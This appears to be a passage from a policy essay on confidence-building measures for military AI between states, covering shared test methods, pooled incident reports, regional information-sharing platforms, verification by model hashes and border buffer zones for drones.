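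States can share test methods without sharing results. One army could tell another that it requires a drone to complete 300 error-free trials for each type of terrain, without revealing that the drone failed over snow. The second army learns that the first is testing properly, if it believes the statement, and may copy the method. Publishing the failure rate over snow would be far more informative, but an enemy could use it to plan tank movements for when there is snow.

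Sharing incident reports has a larger benefit, because serious failures are rare. Suppose ten armies use the same model, each flies 100 missions a year, and a hidden flaw causes an accident about once in 1,000 missions. One army alone would wait ten years on average for its first accident, and might put it down to bad luck. The ten together would have about one a year, and if they shared their reports, they could spot the pattern by the third accident.

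Southeast Asian states already share some sensitive technical information. *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Zaqy Mohamad* (Mohamad, 2025) describes a platform through which members of the regional bloc ASEAN exchange details of malicious software. Reports of poisoned data sets or hidden instructions would suit such a platform, since the attacker is usually a common enemy. Reports of an army's own accidents would suit it less well, because they are more embarrassing and reveal more.

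The Biological Weapons Convention suggests how reporting between states could go wrong. Its parties are supposed to report on their own activities, but Puscas writes that their reports have been few and inconsistent, mainly because states are unwilling to make them. Some reports may also be wrong only because officials were short of time or agencies failed to coordinate. A rival cannot easily tell an honest mistake from a lie, so a careless report can damage trust more than not reporting at all.

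Somebody therefore has to check compliance, which is unusually hard with AI. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show which model a drone carries, and the drone's owner can replace the model within minutes of an inspector leaving. To verify an error rate, inspectors would need the model itself, which an enemy would also need to design the best attacks on it.

Cryptography is a partial answer. A government could publish the hash of each model it has tested without revealing anything useful about the model. If a drone crashed across a border, inspectors could compute the hash of the software in the wreck and compare it with the published list. A match would show that the drone carried a listed version, but not whether the tests were any good or what other drones were carrying, and the government might have listed a hundred versions.

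It is much easier to check what machines do than what is inside them. Two neighbouring countries could agree to keep unmanned aircraft ten kilometres from their border and to telephone at once if one strays. Each could monitor the other by radar without inspecting its code, and the distance would give both sides some time to work out whether an approaching drone was attacking or lost.
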